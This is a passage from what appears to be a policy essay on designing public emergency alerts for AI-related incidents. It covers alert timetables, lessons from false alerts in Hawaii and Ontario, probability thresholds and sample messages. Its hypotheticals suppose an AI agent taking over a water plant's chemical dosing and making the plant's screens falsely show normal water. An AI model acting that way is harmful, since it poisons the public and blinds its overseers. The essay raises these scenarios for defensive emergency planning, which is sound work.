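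None of these triggers show whether AI was involved, which is probably an advantage. In 2021, a water plant operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and changed it back. Officials announced that an intruder had raised it, and a former city manager later suggested that it had been an employee's mistake, but the setting would have been dangerous in either case.

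However, letting such readings send phone alerts automatically would be unwise. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If the sensors at each one wrongly reported dangerous water once in ten years, the country would get about 5,000 false alerts a year, or 14 a day. An automatic trigger would be better used to call the duty officer and start the time limit for a decision. Fully automatic alerts might be justified where several independent sensors detect the same danger and people have only minutes to act, but a contaminated reservoir usually leaves more time to respond than an earthquake.

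### How nuclear plants use the clock

American nuclear plants already combine fixed triggers with human decisions. Their emergencies fall into four classes: a notification of unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency. Each plant has a written list of the instrument readings and other observable conditions that put an event in each class. Once staff declare a class, they must make a fixed set of notifications, and in a general emergency they must also recommend protective action for the public.

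Appendix E to Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires a nuclear plant to be able to classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the relevant readings becoming available to its operators, and then to notify state and local authorities within another 15. The public alert system must be designed so that it can essentially complete the first alert, across a zone of about ten miles around the plant, within about 15 minutes. If every stage took its full time, residents would be alerted about 45 minutes after the first reading, although people often speak of a single 15-minute standard.

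The last limit covers what the system must be able to do, and does not require officials to alert the public every time. The regulation expects them to act immediately when the situation is urgent and to use their judgment when there is more time. This distinction is sensible, but it leaves room for delays like the one in Valencia. The nuclear rules followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when the plant did not declare a general emergency until more than three hours after the trouble began.

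AI developers could not easily copy the first stage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' warning levels for loss of control look rather like nuclear emergency classes, but somebody has to judge whether an AI system's behaviour forms a pattern, which may take months. A nuclear plant also has a fixed address and neighbours who already know what the sirens mean. The nuclear model is much better suited to the places an AI agent might attack. A water company, for example, has instruments and a map of the streets it supplies, so it could declare an emergency class from its own readings without knowing what caused them.

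### Twenty minutes for an attack on a water utility

Suppose an AI agent takes over the controls of a treatment plant and starts adding far too much sodium hydroxide. The time limit should depend on how soon the water reaches people. Let *T* be the shortest time water takes to travel from the plant to a tap, *R* the time most residents need to notice an alert and act on it, and *D* the time before the plant detects the problem. The authority has *T* − *R* − *D* to get the alert onto phones. If *T* is 60 minutes, *R* is 20 and *D* is 10, it has 30 minutes. A 20-minute limit leaves some margin for error.

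The timetable below starts when a plant alarm shows abnormal water and staff find they cannot correct the dose from their screens. It applies where a duty officer has standing authority to issue alerts about contaminated water.

| Minutes | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | First report | The plant operator phones the duty desk, names the chemical and the streets supplied, and says whether staff can stop the flow by hand |
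| 4 to 11 | Verification | The officer rings back on the plant's registered number, while a technician tests the water with equipment that is not connected to the control system |
| 11 to 16 | Decision | The officer applies the four questions on severity, urgency, certainty and protective action, and a colleague checks the area and the message |
| 16 to 20 | Sending | The officer completes a ready-made message and sends it, and both check that it has arrived on a phone in the area |

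The separate test matters because an AI agent that controls the plant could make the plant's screens falsely show that the water is normal. The officer may also call the AI's developer, if known, or an AI safety institute, but those calls must not pause the time limit.

The officer could not send the alert within four minutes if they had to write the message from scratch. In Valencia, sending took 21 minutes after the order, although the judge found that validating the alert in the system took only about two and a half. A standard boil-water notice would be the wrong template here, because boiling does not remove sodium hydroxide. The message would tell people not to drink or use tap water and that boiling it will not help.

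If the officer has not decided by minute 16, the alert should go out unless the separate test has shown that the water is safe. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which no alert goes out until somebody approves it. As with a notice to boil water, following the advice inconveniences people so little that even a small probability of danger justifies the alert. A confirmed report of abnormal water from a plant that has lost control of its dosing indicates a much higher probability. To meet the American minimum for certainty, the officer could report the loss of control, which staff have observed.

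The default should apply only to advice that would do little harm if mistaken, and only in the area the plant supplies. A mistaken evacuation could kill people on the roads, so at minute 16 the decision to evacuate should pass to a named senior official, who would have ten more minutes. No evacuation order should go out without that official's approval.

An attacker could also exploit the rule by phoning in a false report and then blocking the officer's calls until the time ran out. The default should therefore take effect only after the officer has reached the plant on its registered number. If nobody answers, the officer should try the plant's other contacts and send the nearest police or fire crew to the site. A senior official should then decide at minute 16 with whatever evidence they have.

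## Preventing false alerts

If an alert goes out by default when the time limit expires, some alerts will be false. A false alert looks real, but the people who receive it are not in danger. Intruders can send false alerts, but the best-documented ones came from officials or their own equipment. Most of these resulted from drills or software failures, not from officials misjudging evidence.

### The Hawaii missile alert

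At 8:07am on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly warned the whole state, by phone, radio and television, that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message told people to seek shelter immediately and said that this was not a drill. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the preliminary findings of the FCC's investigation.

The agency had been practising for a missile attack for months. Each drill began with a call from a warning officer pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and ended with a test message that stopped at FEMA's gateway. The agency often held these drills without notice to make them realistic. That morning, the night supervisor decided to run one during the change of shift, because it would be difficult to respond then. The incoming supervisor thought the drill was for the departing staff, so was not there to oversee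 it.

The night supervisor telephoned the day shift's warning officers, posing as Pacific Command, and played a recording that began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise". Contrary to the agency's script, the recording also included the text of a real alert, with the sentence "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it over a speakerphone. The one at the terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise, exercise, exercise". He picked the live template from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for tests, and he clicked yes.

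Wiley could not judge whether this account was true because the officer refused to speak to investigators. The FCC accepted it in its final report in April, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. If the officer believed the missile was real, a prompt asking whether he was sure could not have stopped him.

A colleague could have prevented Hawaii's false missile alert. The other officers knew that it was an exercise, but nothing required the officer who sent the alert to consult them. An FCC official told senators that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert (McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). That claim is convincing for that morning, but a second approval would not have helped if the exercise recording had fooled everyone in the room.

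The agency learnt of its mistake within a minute, when the officer's own phone sounded, but took 38 minutes to send a correction by the same route. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which stopped masts and stations from repeating it but did not remove it from phones or send a correction. Staff rang counties and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their lines. At 8:20 they posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter. The governor, who said afterwards that he had not known his Twitter password, shared it at 8:24.

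Staff did not meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert system until 8:27. They spent about four minutes choosing an event code and reaching FEMA, which agreed with their choice in 45 seconds. Writing and sending the message took another 14 minutes. A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so people relying only on their phones could have waited longer than that before learning that the alert was false.

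The agency then wrote a correction template, required that supervisors be told about drills in advance, and asked its software supplier to separate the test and live screens more clearly. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) adds that the two-person rule covers tests as well as real missile alerts. The agency also suspended its missile drills, but staff who stop practising will be slower in a real emergency. McGinnis described a better long-term answer, which is to practise in a closed environment with no connection to the public's phones, such as FEMA's test laboratory.

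### Four other mistakes

The table compares Hawaii's alert with four later ones. The third column is a judgment about each case.

| False alert | What went wrong | Would a second person have stopped it? | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, January 2018 | An officer took a drill for a real attack | Very probably | 38 minutes |
| Pickering, Ontario, January 2020 | An officer used the live system instead of the training one | Probably | 108 minutes |
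| Los Angeles, January 2025 | Software lost the target area | Probably not | About 20 minutes |
| Nevada, December 2025 | Sensors reported an earthquake that did not happen | No person took part | Quickly cancelled |
| United Arab Emirates, June 2026 | Unexplained "technical malfunction" | Unknown | Minutes |

Ontario repeated much of Hawaii's mistake two years later. The Government of Ontario found that duty officers were supposed to log in to the live alert system at each shift change, log out, and then send a practice alert on the training system. The same password opened both systems, and they differed mainly in their colours, fonts and the words "live" and "training". On 12 January 2020, an officer who believed they had switched to the training system sent the public a warning about the Pickering nuclear station. The officer was working a seventh consecutive day, and the system let an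 officer send an alert alone.

The officer recognised the error immediately, but correcting it took much longer than in Hawaii. The agency had a procedure for ending an alert sent in error, but nobody mentioned it that morning. Most supervisors had no training on the system. They debated whether a second alert should interrupt broadcasts as the first had. Pelmorex, the company that owns the system, repeatedly advised against sending one and later explained that it would undermine public trust. At 8:15 a senior official asked to approve the wording, and at 8:48 the minister's office requested a small edit. The correction went out at 9:11.

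A coincidence added to the confusion. Word spread among senior officials that the plant had lost power. Some equipment had in fact briefly lost power overnight, in a reactor already shut for maintenance, but this had nothing to do with the alert. A false AI alert would probably cause similar confusion, because a company that searches its records for signs of an intruder will nearly always find something odd.

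In Los Angeles, an alert about a real danger went to the wrong area. On 9 January 2025, staff tried to warn people near the Kenneth Fire to prepare to evacuate. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025), the software failed to pass on the area's boundary and gave no warning that it was missing, so the alert went to nearly 10 million people. The county cancelled it in 2 minutes and 47 seconds. Los Angeles County (2025) wrote that staff had seen nothing obviously wrong on their screens. A second officer looking at the same map would probably have approved the alert too. The supplier could not reproduce the error, but it added a prompt that warns the sender when a message is about to go to the whole county. This prompt is much more useful than Hawaii's "are you sure?" because it gives the sender a fact they may not know.

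On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent a false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, without any human decision. ShakeAlert's Robert de Groot told KQED that the system had never before delivered an entirely false alert. Five seismometers had appeared to agree, but USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes three of the readings to a single faulty communications link, the fourth to a broken instrument and the fifth to local noise. The five readings were therefore closer to three independent ones. An alert about an AI incident could have the same weakness if a water company's sensors all reported through one control system that an AI agent had taken over.

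Much less is known about the Emirati case. On 26 June 2026, phones sounded an alert about "potential missile threats", some weeks after a war in which Iran attacked the country with more than 2,800 drones and missiles. CNA's *UAE apologises for 'incorrect' missile alerts* reports that people quickly received a second message telling them to disregard the warning. WAM (2026), the state news agency, carried an official apology that gave no cause beyond a malfunction. The fast correction compares well with Hawaii's and Ontario's, but without a published explanation other governments can't tell which safeguard failed.

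### Why most alerts about a rare danger would be false

Better screens and a check by a second person would prevent most of these mistakes, because few of them involved judging uncertain evidence. An officer handling AI incidents will often have to make that kind of judgement. Most reports of a possible emergency will turn out to be false alarms, and some of those will get past even a good check.

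The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that an alert desk receives 50 suspect reports a year, and that on average one report every five years is real. A first check, perhaps a call to the company and the affected utility, passes 95 per cent of the real reports and 2 per cent of the false ones. A second, independent check passes 95 per cent of the real reports that reach it and 5 per cent of the false ones.

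| Per year | All reports | After one check | After two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| False reports | 49.8 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Share that are real | 0.4% | 16% | 78% |
| Real emergencies missed so far | None | 5% | About 10% |

The first check is right about 98 per cent of the time, but false reports so outnumber real ones that five out of six alerts sent on that check alone would be false. Adding the second check reduces false alerts from about one a year to one every 20 years.

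Requiring a second check doubles the share of real emergencies that officials miss and delays justified alerts. If the second check takes ten minutes, an authority with a 20-minute limit has used half its time. Running both checks at once avoids most of the delay. In the water-plant timetable, for example, a technician can test the water while the officer is still on the telephone.

The figures also depend on the second check being independent. If both checks relied on the same developer's call, the second might pass half the false reports instead of 5 per cent, and only about 27 per cent of alerts would be real. Nobody knows how often real AI emergencies will happen, either. If there were one every 50 years instead of every five, only about a quarter of alerts would be real, even with two good checks.

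### How sure should an officer be?

Whether 16 per cent is good enough depends on what the alert asks people to do. As before, *p* is the probability that the danger is real. C_false is the extra cost of sending an alert when there is no danger, including any lost trust, and C_missed is the extra cost of staying silent when there is. Sending risks an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and staying silent risks *p* × C_missed. The officer should therefore send the alert when

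*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

This is the earlier comparison between the harm people would avoid and the cost of the alert, rearranged to give a minimum probability. The costs below are also invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Advice in the alert | C_false | C_missed | Send if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not drink tap water today | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Stay indoors this afternoon | 1 | 9 | 10% |
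| Leave the city tonight | 3 | 1 | 75% |

A report that has passed one check, with a probability of 16 per cent, justifies the first two alerts but falls far short of justifying the third. After a second check, the probability is 78 per cent, which only just justifies an evacuation. The evacuation figures assume that moving a whole city would injure people and that many residents could shelter at home. If staying meant almost certain death, C_missed would be much larger and the minimum probability would fall.

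Officials can use the same method to decide when a second check is worthwhile. In the example, a second check prevents about 0.95 false alerts a year but also blocks about 0.01 real ones. Ignoring delay, it is worthwhile unless a missed alert does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false one, which is almost exactly the ratio for the tap-water notice. If the delay also removed a tenth of each justified alert's benefit, the limit would fall to about 34 times. So officials should probably send the water notice after one good check, wait a few minutes for a second before telling people to stay indoors, and never order an evacuation on one check alone.

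The formula is more useful before an incident, when officials are deciding how much evidence each prepared message requires. They could then give the duty officer a plain instruction, such as to send the water notice once the plant's own staff confirm that they have lost control of the dosing. The officer should not have to apply the formula during an incident, because that would mean guessing *p*, and an officer who wanted to send an alert could easily guess high.

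### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

The largest unknown in C_false is the damage to trust. McGinnis told senators that false alerts can shake public trust and endanger people in later emergencies, and Pelmorex had a similar fear about a second alert in Ontario. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence comes from American weather warnings. Tornado warnings provide the best test because roughly three-quarters of them are false alarms, meaning no tornado follows.

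The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places that had recently had more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. This is the most worrying result because it concerns casualties rather than opinions. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to the warnings, so the explanation that people had stopped listening is an inference.

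Surveys of self-reported behaviour have produced conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match their county's record, which makes their weaker response harder to explain. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published four surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern states. They found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

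Studies of other hazards suggest that false alarms probably do some harm to later responses, though much less than many officials fear. After two hurricanes in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that an earlier needless evacuation had little influence on whether coastal residents would leave again. In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants used advice from a forecast to decide when to salt icy roads. Fewer false alarms made them slightly more willing to follow the advice, but telling them the probability of ice improved their decisions more.

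The evidence from tornado warnings in Oklahoma may understate the problem for AI. People there have received dozens of warnings and know that tornadoes exist, so one more false alarm hardly changes their opinion of the warnings. They can also look at the sky. The public has no experience of AI alerts, so if the first one were false, people would have no other alerts to judge the system by. Even a small effect could add up. In the example with a single check, about five false alerts go out for every real one. If each false alert made 2 per cent of the people still responding stop, nearly 10 per cent would have stopped by the time of the real emergency.

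The Emirates may eventually provide better evidence. On 18 August 2026, less than eight weeks after the false alert, the authorities sent a missile warning and said that Iran had fired two ballistic missiles, neither of which hit land. *UAE says Iran targeted its territory with two missiles after first alert* (Witherspoon, 2026) also mentions a July alert for an attack that never entered the country's territory. A survey of how many residents took shelter after each alert would be more useful to planners than another study of tornadoes, although people who have recently been bombarded may be unusually ready to obey.

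### Checks before sending

The obvious safeguard is to require two people to send an alert, a rule Hawaii adopted. The second officer should read the whole message and also hear the evidence, or at least ask what it is, because they cannot tell from a well-written message alone whether the emergency is real. In Ontario, a colleague asking "What has happened at Pickering?" would probably have stopped the alert.

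It is less clear how widely the two-officer rule should apply. Hawaii requires two officers for every alert and test, whereas McGinnis expected the FCC to recommend the rule for high-impact alerts that affect a large share of the population. The narrower rule seems better where staff are scarce. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five full-time people, allowing for leave and sickness, so a second desk would take about five more. In Ontario, new officers regularly worked alone. A second officer could approve alerts from home. If they do not answer within two minutes, the first officer should be free to send advice that causes little disruption, such as a tap-water notice, but should still wait for another person's approval before sending an evacuation alert.

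Having a second officer check an alert may add less protection than expected, because each officer may rely on the other to notice mistakes. Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines, but a 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that this reduces errors. The check is likely to work better if the second officer judges the danger, the area and the advice independently before seeing what the first has entered.

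The test and live systems need to be hard to confuse. Wiley found that most alerting bodies already hosted them on separate log-in pages or in separate programs, and that some software marked tests with watermarks and colours. Ontario's experience suggests that colours are not enough. Different passwords would help, as would a training system that cannot open while the live one is running. Practice templates should include the word "exercise" in every line that a recipient would see, so that the public can recognise a test sent by mistake.

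Software should also show the sender the finished message, the area on a map and the estimated number of recipients. Ontario's system offered no full preview. According to the Government of Ontario's investigators, FEMA agreed after Hawaii's false alert to require suppliers of alerting software to include functions such as previewing and cancelling alerts. But the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia reported in May 2025 that FEMA had still not fully set up certification for users and outside software suppliers, five years after Congress demanded improvements. The Ontario investigators also found no sign that the province, Pelmorex or the Canadian system's governing council had changed anything because of the Hawaiian alert. Trainees in Ontario had brought it up two months before the Pickering alert, but nobody gave them specific instructions on how to avoid repeating it.

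### Taking back a false alert

Even with these checks, an authority should assume that it will one day send a false alert. Hawaii's agency had not considered the possibility and so had no procedure for it. A correction message written in advance would have saved most of the 14 minutes staff spent writing and sending one. The correction should go out on the same channels as the original alert, because a social media post reaches only some of the people who were frightened. In Ontario, Pelmorex suggested leaving the correction to broadcasters and others, but an official in the provincial Cabinet Office pointed out that no other channel had the same reach.

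The correction should give the time of the alert it withdraws, to help people tell whether an alert that arrives later is new. In Los Angeles, some phones kept receiving old alerts for days after staff had cancelled them. The county first blamed network equipment restarting after power cuts, while Garcia's office later pointed to overloaded networks, long alert durations and messages without unique identifiers. Los Angeles County now puts the date and time in its messages.

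Staff also need the right to retract an alert without further approval. In Ontario the officer knew within seconds that the alert was false, and the deputy minister knew by 7:41, 18 minutes after it was sent. Officials spent the remaining 90 minutes deciding whether and how to tell everyone else. An officer who has sent an alert by accident should cancel it, then send the prepared correction, then ring a supervisor. Five minutes seems a reasonable limit, since Los Angeles cancelled its alert in under three.

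This right should cover only alerts that nobody meant to send. If an officer has warned a town about its water based on a report that then begins to look doubtful, a hasty retraction could be worse than the original mistake, because people would start drinking the water again. The officer should retract that alert only when new evidence has brought the probability of danger below the level that justified sending it. For tap water that level might be 1 per cent, and a reassuring call from the company whose AI agent caused the scare would not be enough to bring the probability below it.

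## Writing the messages in advance

The timetable for the poisoned water supply allows four minutes for completing and sending the alert, which is realistic only if most of the text already exists. Few American authorities seem to have that text ready. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) reports that FEMA trained more than 1,200 people in alert writing between 2020 and 2023, and that only about a tenth of them said they had already drafted a 90-character message. Researchers writing in Communication Currents called the odds of producing a successful short warning from scratch in a fast-moving emergency "slim".

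### What the message has to contain

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), written for FEMA after a review of more than 200 studies, is the standard account of what makes people act on a warning. A good message names the sender, describes the danger and how it will affect people, gives the location, and explains what to do and when to start and finish. The wording should be clear, specific and consistent. Responses will still vary, because they also depend on age, gender and past experience.

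Most of those studies concern dangers that people can see or hear. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) looked at nuclear power accidents instead, and concluded that people's response depends on what the warning contains and how it reaches them. People can't see radiation or a tampered chemical dose, so nuclear accidents are probably the closest comparison for many AI incidents.

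Jeannette Sutton, who studies warnings at the University at Albany, and her colleagues turned the five contents into ready-made sentences. They took apart 470 message templates from eight American metropolitan areas and sorted the pieces. Fifteen specialists checked the facts for most of the hazards, and communication experts then removed jargon and phrases that might stigmatise people. The resulting Warning Lexicon covers 48 hazards, with 93 descriptions of their effects and 112 protective actions.

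Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, tested this wording in an experiment on blackouts, law enforcement incidents, infectious diseases, heavy snow and chemical releases. Participants read either a Lexicon message, a typical message with parts missing, or a typical message with all five parts. The Lexicon message did best on understanding, belief and people's confidence that they could follow its instructions.

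The result is encouraging because the Lexicon outperformed even complete messages, so its phrasing or layout seems to help too. But the participants were in no danger. Sutton and her co-authors acknowledge that people in hypothetical scenarios overestimate how readily they would act, and that no experiment can reproduce the barriers they would face in a real emergency.

### Why people check before they act

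In simulations of a shooting and an explosion at an American college, however, only about one in five alert recipients took protective action immediately (*Wireless Emergency Alert messages*).

Most people start by assuming they are safe, and an alert has to persuade them otherwise in a few lines on a phone. They must understand the message, believe it, accept that it applies to them and decide what to do. In the process they look out of the window, ring a relative or search for news, which researchers call milling. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) counts milling, finding family members and getting ready as part of the delay between receiving a warning and acting on it.

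The calculation for the treatment plant should include that gap. It allowed residents 20 minutes to notice the alert and act. If a vague message made them spend another ten minutes checking, the authority would have 20 minutes instead of 30 to get the alert onto phones, and the 20-minute limit would leave no margin.

People may well take longer to check whether an alert about an AI incident is true. Contaminated water can look normal, and someone who searches for confirmation may find forgeries. The alert therefore has to supply some of the reassurance they would otherwise look for. It helps to name a sender they know and a street they recognise, and to describe the harm plainly. Sutton told Whole Community News (2024) that describing the hazard makes a message seem more trustworthy and accurate, because people can see why they should follow the instructions.

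### Ninety characters or 360

American phone alerts had a limit of 90 characters until 2019, when the longer 360-character form arrived. For the poisoned treatment plant, 90 characters allow something like this illustration, which uses 86:

> Millbrook tap water UNSAFE. Do not drink, cook or wash with it. Boiling will not help.

The shortened message still includes the place, the danger and the action to take. It omits who sent it, that the water burns, what to do after drinking it, and when the advice ends. A resident might reasonably suspect a prank, and would have to look elsewhere for the missing information.

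In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) found that only 8.5 per cent of the real American alerts they checked contained all five contents. Olson later reported in a presentation for FEMA that 2.9 per cent of the 90-character messages and 21.1 per cent of the 360-character ones were complete. The short form makes a complete warning difficult, but nearly four in five of the longer messages also left something out, and more space would not have fixed those. In written testimony titled *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Sutton (2025) called the record "unacceptable".

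On 25 June 2026, the FCC formally proposed dropping the short form. Its *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) set 29 September as the deadline for replies to comments. Writing one version instead of two would save a little time and avoid inconsistencies between them. The change would disadvantage people with old phones, though by 2023 more than 95 per cent of phones sold in America could show the longer form. Until the rule changes, an authority should prepare both versions.

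The FCC also asks whether alerts should display a symbol that matches the emergency. A water alert should show a tap rather than a robot, because a picture of a robot would not help people work out what to do.

### When nobody knows the cause

Officials who send an alert within 20 minutes will often not know what caused the danger. Jon Truby, who is studying how disaster law could apply to AI, argues in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* that the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and that AI's role might become clear only later, or never. The wording therefore has to work whether or not AI's role is ever established.

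The simplest solution is to describe the effect and what people should do, and leave out the cause. The Lexicon's template for a 911 outage already does this by naming the affected area, warning of delays and giving another number to call. Callers need that number whether an AI agent, a software bug or a severed cable caused the outage.

The first message should mention AI only if doing so changes what people should do. If callers are using cloned voices to impersonate the police, residents need to know that a familiar voice does not prove who is calling. If a popular AI assistant is giving out dangerous instructions, the alert has to name the product so that people know to stop using it. Officials should confirm the fault themselves before making this exception to the rule against naming a suspected culprit, because a mistaken alert could ruin an innocent company within hours.

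There are good reasons to tell people more. They have been put at risk and are entitled to know by what. Saying nothing about AI also leaves room for rumour, and if an authority admits days later that it suspected AI from the start, it will look as though it was protecting somebody.

In *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Walpole and colleagues (2025) showed 579 Sacramento residents alerts about a civil disturbance, a dam failure or a wildfire, only some of which named the hazard. Naming it improved understanding and made people think better of the organisation that sent the alert. For wildfires, where people found the advice difficult to follow, it also made them more confident that they could act.

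But the hazard in those messages was the thing that could hurt people, such as the fire, and nobody tested whether it helped to add who had lit it. In the water example, the hazard is the caustic water, which the alert names. The study is a good reason not to write "water emergency, follow instructions", but it has little bearing on whether to mention AI.

Saying "We do not yet know the cause." would answer part of the complaint about secrecy. But the sentence takes 30 characters, including the space before it, and adding it to the water alert below would mean cutting "Use bottled water." It probably belongs on an official web page, where officials can also explain what investigators suspect and how sure they are. Officials should commit beforehand to publishing the cause there once they have good evidence, even if it embarrasses the government or a company the government has praised, because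 otherwise the critics have the better argument.

### Three sample alerts

These example messages are for an invented American county and have not been tested with the public. They follow the Lexicon's advice to put a familiar sender first, avoid unfamiliar abbreviations, and capitalise the few words that matter most. For messages of this length, the Lexicon recommends giving the sender, danger, place, action and time, in that order.

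The first, at 347 characters, is for the treatment plant that has added too much sodium hydroxide after a cyberattack:

> Millbrook County Emergency Office: Tap water in Millbrook city is UNSAFE and can burn skin, mouth and throat. STOP using it NOW. Do not drink, cook or wash with it. Boiling does NOT make it safe. Use bottled water. Call 911 if you have burns or trouble swallowing. Wait for an all-clear from this office. Next update by 6 PM on the county website.

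The alert leaves out the chemical's name because few people would recognise it, and the cyberattack because mentioning it would not change the advice. Its weakest sentence is "Use bottled water", because shops may sell out within the hour and some residents cannot get to one. The update at six should include where to collect water and who to ring for a delivery. A real alert should also include the web address, which will fit if it is short.

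If the attack had stopped the water instead of contaminating it, nearly all of this would be wrong. The Lexicon's template for that case tells people to avoid the affected area and wait for instructions, which doesn't help residents much. A better message would be "Save the water you have for drinking", followed by the address of a collection point. The Lexicon has no template for contaminated water, because American law prescribes some of the wording. A county should therefore get its water regulator to approve the text long before an emergency.

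For forged evacuation orders during a wildfire, a sheriff might send this, at 352 characters:

> Millbrook County Sheriff: DO NOT use Canyon Road. It leads TOWARD the wildfire. Messages and calls ordering people to leave that way are FALSE, even if you know the voice. East Millbrook residents: STAY where you are for now. Be ready to leave. If the fire comes closer, go NORTH on Mill Road. Next update by 8 PM on local radio and the county website.

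This message puts the action before the explanation because some residents may already be in their cars. It also gives a reason they can check for themselves by looking at the smoke or a map.

The message still has a serious flaw, because "even if you know the voice" might lead people to ignore a genuine call from a neighbour or a deputy an hour later. The forger could also send almost the same text with the roads reversed, so people can't tell from the wording alone which message is real. "If the fire comes closer" requires frightened people to judge distance through smoke, so an officer who knows the fire's position should replace that phrase with a landmark.

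The last illustration, at 323 characters, ends the water emergency:

> Millbrook County Emergency Office: ALL CLEAR for Millbrook city. The alert sent at 2:10 PM on May 4 has ended. Independent lab tests at 12 places show tap water is SAFE again. BEFORE USING IT, run every cold tap for 5 minutes. Throw out ice and drinks made with tap water since noon on May 4. Test results: county website or 555-0142.

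People may still need to act after a contamination all-clear, because the pipes inside their homes may still hold bad water. The Lexicon leaves out all-clears on the grounds that they require no protective action. The five minutes here is an invented figure, and the water company would have to supply the real one. A better version would also start with the instruction to run the tap, because somebody who stops reading at "SAFE" may fill a glass before doing so.

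The word "independent" is worth including, despite using 12 characters with the space, because residents have good reason to ask whether the results came from the plant's own control system.

### Reaching people the first message misses

Each alert should direct people to an official page that shows its exact text, the time it went out and whether it still applies. Staff need to build the page beforehand, host it on computers that do not depend on the systems most likely to be attacked, and test that it can cope with a whole county opening it at once. A recorded telephone line and local radio should carry the same information for people whose internet connection has failed.

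Translation is much easier before an emergency than during one. American phones that accept 360 characters can also receive alerts in Spanish, but the Lexicon is only in English, and most American emergency agencies have no translators on staff. A translator can translate a fixed template months ahead, leaving gaps for the place and time. Native speakers should then check the finished message with the gaps filled, since a street name can make the surrounding grammar wrong. Sending all the languages together would avoid a delay like the one in Wales during the wildfire alert.

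Many English speakers also struggle with official prose. The Lexicon cites an estimate that more than half of Americans aged 16 to 74 read below sixth-grade level, which is roughly the level of an 11-year-old. The usual readability formulas are unreliable for texts as short as an alert, so it is sensible to test the draft by showing it to people who find reading hard and asking what they would do.

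Phone alerts come with a sound and a vibration, which help people who are deaf or blind notice them but don't help them understand the message. Authorities should try each template with a screen reader, which may misread capitals, and put a sign-language video of it on the official page. People must also be able to follow the advice. The Lexicon's wildfire wording includes a line for people who are alone and cannot leave, with a number to call. Alerts about water or power need a similar line for people who cannot carry bottles or who rely on electrical equipment.

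The Lexicon's blackout template is an unusually good starting point for a message about a planned electricity shutdown, because it is written for planned outages. It includes start and end times, a warning that medical equipment may stop working, and an instruction to store food and water.

### False videos after a real alert

On 29 July 2025, phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts. Within minutes, AI-generated videos of enormous waves were spreading on social media, some made to look as if they had been filmed from an aeroplane window. Many had millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers could respond (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*).

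The number of views a video gets doesn't measure the harm it does. A person who saw a video of a giant wave and went uphill still followed the alert, though perhaps in more of a panic. The damage may come afterwards, when the real wave is small and people remember the warning and the videos as one exaggeration. A false all-clear would be much worse, because it could send people back to the beach while the danger continued. In an AI incident, someone might release one on purpose.

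Staff cannot rebut every fake, and a rebuttal can introduce a rumour to people who had not heard it. They should answer only fakes that could change what people do, such as a false all-clear, a false evacuation route or a fake number for emergency help. The authority can write most of these replies in advance, such as "The alert is still in force. Do not drink the water." Somebody on each shift should be assigned to watch for dangerous fakes and have direct contacts at the main social media companies. If a fake puts people in danger and ordinary posts are not reaching them, a second phone alert may be justified.

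Regular updates help too. If the first alert promises news by six, the authority should publish something at six even if nothing has changed. Otherwise, people checking for confirmation will find only what others have posted.

All this assumes that the channels still work. A practitioner writing in Crisis Response Journal points out that a technology failure could cut off emergency broadcasts while false information is circulating. Truby suggests sending authenticated messages by older methods such as radio. Radio is a good fallback, but listeners need to know the station and the presenter before the emergency, because instructions read by a stranger are no easier to verify than a text.

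### A register of senders and templates

Truby also proposes that governments "register trusted senders and alert templates" so that messages can reach people when systems are unstable. This is one sentence in a broader UN-coordinated plan for AI emergencies, and he does not say who would keep the register or how it would work.

The United States already has half of this idea in place, since FEMA approves senders and issues their credentials. A shared collection of templates would add more, because a small county could borrow wording that had already been checked by specialists and translated, and neighbouring authorities would be less likely to contradict each other. The collection would not help messages get through a broken network, although Truby hopes it would. Publishing the templates would also make alerts slightly easier to imitate, but that seems a minor drawback because anyone can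 already copy a real alert from their phone.

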